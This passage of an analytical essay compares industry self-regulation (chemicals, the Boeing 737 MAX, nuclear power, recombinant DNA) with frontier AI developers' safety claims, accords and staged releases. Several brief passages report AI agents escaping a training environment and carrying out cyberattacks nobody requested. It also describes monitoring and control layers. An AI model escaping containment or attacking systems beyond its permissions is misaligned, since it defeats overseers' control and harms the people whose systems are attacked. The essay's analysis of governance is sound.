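The industry responded to the criticism by replacing the programme's leaders, bringing in outside inspectors and designing a way to discipline companies that fell short, according to King's essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* He thought these changes had started to work, but later evidence is less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after outside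 certification became compulsory in 2005 and found no detectable effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. Inspectors can confirm that a company follows the required procedures, but they can't enforce a pollution limit if those procedures don't set one.

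The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme and considers it a success. In July 2026 it announced a third consecutive year of record-low injury rates and said that member companies were three times as safe as the chemical business overall (*Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate*, 2026). These figures don't show that the programme caused the difference, because large, well-equipped companies are more likely to join. Injury rates also measure the kind of harm that companies already have their own reasons to prevent.

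### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have never been trusted unconditionally, because a regulator can ground their products. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work on new aircraft. An airliner is so complicated that few people outside the company that makes it understand its details. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

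Delegation also had a good record. US passenger airlines flew from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident. Boeing's 777 entered service in 1995 and had no fatal crash until 2013.

The FAA used to appoint these representatives itself, and they dealt directly with its specialists. Under an arrangement that began at Boeing in 2009, the company chose and managed them, and the FAA supervised them less directly.

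The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS force the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

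The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing did not pass on important knowledge. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

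Boeing also had a financial reason to downplay the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that describing the software as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, so they decided to present it as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. The software did not appear in the pilots' manual, and many pilots learned of it only after the first crash.

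JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the investigators' main themes, including production pressure, faulty assumptions, a "culture of concealment" and conflicted representation. The representation was conflicted because Boeing paid the people who were supposed to act for the FAA and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported potential undue pressure. The investigators also blamed the FAA for "numerous oversight lapses and accountability gaps", as quoted in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. After the Lion Air crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

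Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary recommended in January 2020 that the FAA improve the delegation system rather than abandon it. These conclusions can be reconciled, because delegation worked reasonably well for decades and the investigators' strongest evidence concerns representatives who answered to the company more than to the regulator.

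Unlike Ethyl, Boeing paid heavily for its failure. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reported that regulators grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States, and that the company lost billions of dollars. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including compensation to airlines and bereaved families, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Congress had already required the FAA to approve each of the company's representatives and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

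Boeing's managers could have predicted that a fatal design fault would be ruinous, but they went ahead anyway. Delay was certain to cost the company money immediately, and they thought a crash, whose losses would come later, was unlikely. A heavy penalty may therefore do little to prevent such faults unless the people who notice them can safely report them to someone with the power to act.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

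The best-known success began with a near-disaster in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck 18 months earlier at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but the industry had no reliable way to share what it knew, and the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

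Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO circulates reports of faults and sends teams of experienced people, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams watch the operators at work and give the plant a grade. INPO reveals the grades to the companies' chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its grade.

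In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over 100 interviews and concluded that INPO had helped to transform an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. Performance did improve a great deal. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and nearly 90% by 2000.

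These figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and some weak plants closed. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry.

Still, INPO had several sources of power that Responsible Care lacked. One was shared financial liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The limit was $5 million per reactor at the time of Three Mile Island and is now more than $150 million. With about 95 reactors, the industry could owe around $15 billion for one company's mistake. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact"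 and argues that Three Mile Island made plant owners realise they were each other's insurers. Another serious accident might also have turned the public against nuclear power and closed well-run plants along with bad ones.

Insurance gave INPO a more routine kind of influence. Devanney notes that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insured without belonging to INPO. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a bad inspection can cost a company money even if nothing goes wrong.

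INPO could also turn to the regulator, the NRC. For years, INPO's inspectors had pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives soon left. King and Lenox repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which INPO seldom needed to call on.

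Finally, the companies lost little by helping a competitor. Most of them sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so a safety improvement at one plant did not take customers from another. Chemical companies compete for the same buyers, as do AI companies, so members of a voluntary accord in either industry may not be as willing to share safety improvements.

INPO has made mistakes. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back high-pressure water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time. The owner later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC, and paid $28 million. INPO also keeps its grades secret from the public, which encourages operators to speak frankly, but outsiders have to take much of the system on trust. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety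 and Nuclear Economics*, a critical study written after the 2011 Fukushima accident, lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the industry's problems. Japan had its own peer-review body before Fukushima, and in 2012 the industry replaced it with a stronger one that borrowed from INPO.

Even INPO's supporters doubt that other industries can easily copy it. In 2015 its former chief executive, James Ellis, gave a talk at Stanford University subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" (Ellis 2015, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). Nuclear operators were few, already had a strong regulator, and could not escape the consequences of each other's accidents. They had also been through the Three Mile Island accident, which INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls the industry's "first significant wake-up call".

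### Genetic engineering

Molecular biologists warned about the risks of genetic engineering before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that could cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

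In July 1974, Berg and 10 other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance and those that would insert DNA from tumour viruses. They admitted that the risk was potential, not demonstrated. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law required it.

The request was more believable than most warnings from makers because it restrained its own signatories. Several of them were leaders in the field, and the pause delayed their work as well as their competitors'.

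About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Using weakened bacteria was a technical advance because it made safety less dependent on people following the rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

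The guidelines had some force. Universities had to set up committees to review experiments, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose NIH funding. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost research grants and resigned as head of his division after he gave recombinant DNA to two patients in 1980 without the necessary approval. For private companies, however, compliance was voluntary.

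Critics accepted that the scientists were sincere but objected to how they had defined the problem. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this turned a broad political question into a technical one, which molecular biologists were the obvious people to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none became law.

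The organisers could reasonably defend their narrow agenda. They had three and a half days, and they could do something about escaping bacteria sooner than they could settle the ethics of altering human genes. The narrow agenda probably helped them to agree, but it also left other people with little say in whether, rather than how, the research should go ahead.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, non-scientists helped set the safety rules. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents, none of them experts in the field, to study the issue. After questioning scientists on both sides for months, the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

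Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA research of this kind, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Later experiments suggested that most of the work was much less dangerous than the scientists had feared, so their precautions may have had little to prevent. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can stop voluntarily for a short time and write workable rules, but much weaker evidence that they could have controlled a hazard as serious as the one they imagined.

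### How far the comparisons go

The five cases here, three failures and two successes, can't be used to estimate how often makers fail. They were chosen to include some successes, so the 60% failure rate among them reflects that choice.

A list of the most famous cases would be no better, since people remember disasters, and a company that finds a fault in a new product and quietly cancels it leaves historians almost nothing to study. Suppose 200 makers each controlled a serious hazard on their own, and 20 of them failed badly. If historians write about half of the failures but only one in 90 of the successes, readers will learn of 10 failures and two successes. Makers will appear to fail five times out of six, although the true rate is one in 10.

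Some failures go unrecorded too, especially when the harm is slow and the maker controls the research. In 1950 a historian might well have listed leaded petrol as a success, because the factories had become safer and nearly all the published studies were reassuring. These missing failures bias the record in favour of makers, and nobody knows whether this outweighs the bias towards remembering disasters.

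Improvements after a disaster are also hard to interpret. Responsible Care and INPO both began when their industries were under intense public and government pressure, which might have led to safer plants anyway. The explanation for INPO's success also relies mostly on evidence from one industry. Shared liability, insurance, a strong regulator and limited competition were all present, so this case alone can't show which mattered most. King and Lenox similarly cautioned that their own research, though it covered thousands of plants, examined only one programme.

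Calculating how often makers failed to control their hazards would require a list of hazards drawn up before anyone knew how each would turn out, then followed for decades. No such list exists. The studies of Responsible Care come closest, but cover only one industry. They could draw on emissions reports that the government required from both members and non-members, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

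## What have frontier AI developers said about who should build AI?

Ethyl and Boeing were defending products they already sold, but several frontier AI developers had nothing to sell when they explained why they should build a technology they considered dangerous. Their emails, charters and essays show which of the four steps of the exclusivity claim (danger, control, superiority and exclusion) they have asserted since 2015.

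### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and staff would be paid like start-up employees. He also said they would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and the two helped to found OpenAI that December. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

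Altman took the danger for granted and didn't say how anyone would control it. His exclusion step was mild, since he objected only to Google building AI first. The email doesn't explain why he singled out Google. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, legal experts and nonprofit groups, attributes to the founders the view that a company answerable to shareholders must not be the one to build what might be the most powerful technology ever created. On that account, they thought OpenAI would be the better maker because of who owned it, without claiming to be better engineers.

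A claim based on ownership depends on who the owners are, and within about two years OpenAI's founders were using it against each other. They agreed that they couldn't trust Google with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, but they couldn't agree to trust any one founder with it. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that his terms for a new company gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

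In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed, as a safeguard, bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Control would therefore have rested with OpenAI's own directors, who were to be Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board itself would elect.

### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI took nearly the opposite position to claiming that only it could make AGI safe. It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so safely. It worried that the last stage of development might become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance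 of success in the next two years".

In this promise, OpenAI asserts that AGI is dangerous and, unusually, commits to excluding itself. But OpenAI would decide whether a competitor was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI, and would settle the details case by case. A company convinced that its competitors are careless would never have to step aside, so the promise still depends on the superiority step. OpenAI also used the charter to justify staying in front, arguing that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

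In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2025, *Not for Private Gain* listed it as unknown what would happen to the clause under a proposed restructuring. A year later, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles for the company without repeating the promise, which Euronews (2026) reported as a change of position. Altman did expect periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In those periods the leading companies would wait together, whereas under the charter OpenAI would have stopped competing.

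### The race to the top

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company argued that AI might have an enormous impact within a decade and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It did not claim to know whether control was possible. It considered optimistic scenarios, in which existing methods would be almost enough, and pessimistic ones, in which the problem had no solution. A company that takes the pessimistic scenarios seriously can't also promise that AI will be safe in its hands. Anthropic said that its job in those scenarios would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

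Anthropic's reason for building frontier models anyway was partly about research, since some dangers, and some remedies, appear only in the most capable systems. The rest of its case is what Amodei calls the race to the top. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not a particular careful firm takes part.
2. The size of the risk depends on how they build it.
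3. A careful firm at or near the front can change how the others build it.
4. That influence reduces the risk by more than the firm's own work increases it.

If all four are true, the careful firm's presence makes everyone safer, including people who never use its products. The argument includes claims of danger, a conditional form of control, and superiority, at least in the sense that the firm must be more careful than its competitors. It does not depend on exclusion, because the benefit comes from competitors that stay in business and copy good practices.

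Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the race to the top is not an attempt to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. This matters because a plan to finish first would give the winner a reason to hold everyone else back afterwards.

Amodei says that competitors can adopt published safety techniques, and that detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. His most specific example of influence is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since there are few top researchers and every company wants them, but he gives no figures and names no practice that spread this way.

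Safety frameworks are probably the best public example of AI developers copying each other. These policies set out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind the following May. Anthropic's example was not the only pressure, because governments were also asking for such policies, notably around the British AI safety summit in November 2023.

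A newer case has the same difficulty. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Amodei observes that an industry accord later that month called for similar steps. The accord calls for an outside auditor, who might see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. It also followed a summer in which AI agents attacked systems they were not supposed to access, which gave every company a reason to act.

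The fourth premise is the hardest to defend because, as Amodei concedes, a leading company also speeds up the field. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without the careful firm, and that its example reduces this to 8%. If the extra competition leaves less time for precautions and so raises the risk by a quarter, the chance is back at 10%. If it raises the risk by more than that, the world would have been safer without the firm. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices show that the company was willing to put caution ahead of its commercial interests, but not how much faster its competitors moved because Anthropic existed.

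### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

Altman's email and Anthropic's argument both assume that powerful AI will arrive regardless. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave the fullest defence of this assumption in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which discusses AI far more capable even than AGI. They argued that the benefits of superintelligence are huge, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of organisations trying to build it is growing fast. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

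OpenAI was itself one of those organisations. Its founders started it because of Google, some of its staff left to start Anthropic, and Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023. Each founder treated the existing companies as proof that AI was coming, so each new company became further evidence for the next founder.

The premise can also be true of each firm alone but false of all of them together. Suppose five firms are equally close to a breakthrough. Each can truthfully say that if it quit, one of the other four would get there at about the same time. But the five might still be able to change the date by agreement. In 1974, molecular biologists agreed to pause some of their experiments and did, although they had far less money at stake and the pause was short.

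The premise is stronger today than it was in 2015. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are close behind the leading closed ones, so if one American company withdrew, it would probably not delay powerful AI for long. But the followers made some of their progress because the leaders had shown what was possible, and nobody can observe how quickly they would have moved otherwise.

Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, its date is not fixed, and events in 2026 showed that a company can slow its own work. OpenAI says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six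 weeks (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The competitive disadvantage OpenAI described supports the developers' view that one firm's restraint lets others gain ground. It also suggests that a pause by all of them would put each one at less of a disadvantage.

Amodei still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but in September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If so, any speedup caused by Anthropic and its competitors added to the risk. He replies that extra time was less valuable when models were weak. Slowing down in 2023 to study how AI might deceive people, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

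That answer is reasonable for laboratory research but less so for governments, because legislators could have used the years when AI was less capable even if researchers could not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses".

### Access for everyone, built by a few

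OpenAI has more recently emphasised the danger that a few people will control AI. In *Our principles*, Altman contrasted a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people, and called the second much better. That month he also wrote on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. The only remedy he saw was to share the technology widely so that "no one" has the ring. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They described a world with widely distributed power as safer, because more people could help society withstand AI's disruptions. One of the company's three main goals is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

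This statement is mostly about who uses AI, so it doesn't clearly reject the exclusion step. A telephone monopoly can put a telephone in every home, as AT&T nearly did, and still decide what anyone may connect to the line. Similarly, a company that serves a billion people with models whose weights it keeps private can change those models, raise the price or cut someone off. Altman partly addressed this by writing that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone and that these decisions need democratic processes. He did not say what the processes would be, and OpenAI had admitted in 2023 that it did not yet know how to design one.

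Supporters of broad access also have to address misuse, because AI that helps everyone will help some people who mean harm. Altman argued that society should build defences, such as medical countermeasures that work against many different pathogens, and use AI to repair insecure software before attackers find the flaws. He also accepted that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience. He and Amodei differ less than their slogans suggest, since both would sell AI widely, hold back some abilities and keep the best models' weights private.

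### Democratic countries first

Developers assert the exclusion step most openly when they discuss countries. Altman argued in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the United States and its allies had to ensure that a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, wrote in February 2025 that democracies should lead in developing AI. Amodei has said that failing to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for shared international standards and includes a section headed "The United States should lead".

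These claims are about a different danger than developers' warnings that an AI system might escape control. Preventing an escape takes engineering skill, and a Chinese laboratory might have as much of it as an American one. When Amodei warns about authoritarian states, he mainly fears that a government will use a perfectly obedient system for surveillance and repression. Elections and independent courts help protect against that, but they do little to stop a badly trained model from misbehaving. A race between countries may make such accidents more likely by leaving each side less time for testing.

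Amodei doesn't assume that democratic governments are safe. In the June essay he warned that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and he asked for rules that would make autonomous weapons subject to oversight by courts and legislatures. He also welcomed a hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. But the national argument is convenient for American developers, because it gives each of them a reason to keep building even if it is no safer than its American competitors.

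### What changed in autumn 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly asked for transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures. In the June essay, Amodei said this was no longer enough and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

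In his September essay, Amodei added a limit on speed, for two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand it, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He did not treat the attacks as OpenAI's failure alone, because Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents. He compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

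On 29 September, Amodei, Musk, Brockman and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company should have four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
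- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

Jensen Huang, who had accused Amodei of wanting AI for himself, signed the same two-page accord as Amodei. The accord is voluntary, and three of its four layers belong to the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

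Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei went further in his second essay, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and let the government block training as well as release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. On the same day, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

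Altman and Brockman published their own memo that day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

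To measure capability, they suggested *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). Lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". One advantage is that different companies could calculate this single number on the same text. But a threshold is supposed to track danger, and a model's skill at predicting text does not show what it will do when someone gives it a computer and a goal.

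AI developers now describe the danger as greater than they did in 2015 and sound less sure that AI can be controlled. In April, Altman wrote that no AI laboratory "can ensure a good future alone". He and Brockman later warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". A week after OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that the people closest to the risks can't do their work without close collaboration with outside experts, and that the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak.

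### Do the proposals still reserve the frontier?

A company that admits it needs inspectors may still prefer few competitors. None of the 2026 proposals limits frontier AI development to named firms or bars new ones, and some of the developers' proposals protect small firms. Amodei's testing rule would apply only above a threshold of computing power, and OpenAI argued in 2023 that companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold should not need licences or audits. The rules would also restrain the companies proposing them, which have the most capable models and so would be the first to face a blocked release.

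The effect on newcomers depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability scale, a newcomer's model scores 60, and both normally gain 20 points a year. If a rule holds everyone to 10 points a year, the newcomer will stay 40 points behind. If the rule instead sets a ceiling of 120, the leader has to wait after one year, and the newcomer catches up after three. OpenAI's thresholds resemble the ceiling, at least until the leader proves its safeguards and moves on. A speed limit of the kind Amodei wants could preserve the gap or let newcomers close it, depending on whether it applies to companies that are still catching up. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no firm would lose out by being careful, but a rule that preserved every company's position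 would also keep the leaders ahead.

Who writes the standards matters as well. Under the White House accord, the signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but companies that do not yet exist cannot take part. When American engineers wrote a national boiler code, the committee included insurers and boiler users, who had no reason to keep new boiler makers out. Amodei's plan gives more of this work to government and outside evaluators. Altman and Brockman said that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

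## How do safety warnings accompany announcements of new AI capabilities?

When a developer announces a new AI model, it often says that the model can do something impressive, that this ability is dangerous, and that only certain people may use it for now. OpenAI announced GPT-2 this way in 2019. Anthropic did the same in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and OpenAI did so again in September with a model called Astra.

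### The parts of an announcement

OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that it would soon release Astra broadly, but that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Announcements like this, which combine a striking ability, a warning and access limited to a favoured group, usually also come with a system card that supplies the developer's evidence.

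A safety warning is more believable if the developer turns customers away because of it, and well-known partners with early access add to its credibility. But the developer usually picks these partners, and they may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model early, partly to remove that worry.

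The form of the evidence determines how much of it outsiders can check. If a model finds a flaw in public software, the software's maintainers can confirm it. If the developer reports a score on a public test, outsiders need access to the model to repeat it. If the test is private and the developer is holding the model back, readers have only the developer's word. A restricted release therefore keeps outsiders from using the model, which is the most direct check, when the developer is making its largest claims.

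### One result, two messages

Suppose a developer reports that its model found serious flaws in software that every hospital uses. A hospital's head of security learns from the report that attackers may soon have such a tool and that the hospital would benefit from having it first. The report therefore helps sell the model, even if the developer adds no sales pitch.

In computer security, the ability that makes an AI model dangerous is also the one customers want, so a developer has a commercial reason to publicise results that demonstrate it. OpenAI and Anthropic had an additional reason in September, when, as Axios noted, both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Most older hazards did not help sell the product. The risk of a boiler explosion did not attract buyers to high-pressure steam engines, and Ethyl kept the word "lead" out of its advertising.

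Some results warn of a danger without also advertising the product. If a developer reports that its model ignored instructions or attacked a system without being asked, the report warns the public and puts customers off.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. The company reported that the model wrote coherent paragraphs and matched or beat the best results on many language tests, then said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the full dataset, as EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that month.

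OpenAI released the model in stages, each version larger than the last: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

Four research organisations examined the August version and the unreleased full model. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers thought GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had selected some of the model's better articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. These findings from outside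 the company were some evidence of danger, but only of what someone could do with the model.

GPT-2's text turned out to be hard to detect. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of it, and said this was too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, and the detector also flags 5% of the human-written ones. It will correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

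#### Replication and misuse

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had publicly released a full-size model, and two other developers had also chosen to release their language models in stages. OpenAI's example had succeeded, but only for a time. Soon after the August release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too* that they had built their own 1.5-billion-weight version at Brown University, and they made its weights available to everyone. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate.

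OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or instances of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, barely more than the 6.72 of the version already public, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

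The absence of known misuse has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have helped people prepare, or misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it. The Brown replica counts somewhat against the idea that the delay prevented harm, because for more than two months anyone could obtain a model of that size, and OpenAI detected no wave of machine-written propaganda afterward.

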